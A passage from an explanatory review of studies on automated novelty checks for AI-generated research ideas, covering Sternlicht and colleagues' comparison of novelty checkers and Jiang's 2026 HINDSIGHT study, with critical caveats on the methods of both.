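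Sternlicht and colleagues also found that two purpose-built novelty checks, including one from the AI Scientist's second version, were less accurate than a simple prompt that cost up to 32 times less. The same caution applies to this result, because their test defined "novel" as good enough for a top conference and counted every idea from the older model as not novel. It would have marked a check wrong for correctly passing a dull idea with no precedent.

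Some evidence suggests that high novelty scores go to ideas that nobody later pursues. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had a model propose 200 ideas, half of them with the help of papers published before June 2023. Jiang then used an automated comparison to look for similar work among 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. It found matches for 81% of the ideas written with access to papers and 42% of the others. Yet an AI judge gave the ideas written without papers a higher average novelty score, 7.11 against 6.68 out of 10.

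Among the ideas written with papers, those with higher novelty scores were also less likely to resemble influential later work (correlation −0.29). An agent that kept only its highest-scoring ideas might therefore discard some of the more promising ones. But the correlation is weak and comes from a single judge, Qwen3-32B, which is much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Jiang also acknowledges that the method favors conformity, because an idea that opens an entirely new direction may have no match within 30 months. The study did not check whether the successful ideas already existed before June 2023. A copy of a popular earlier paper would probably resemble many later papers too, and a low novelty score for it would be correct.
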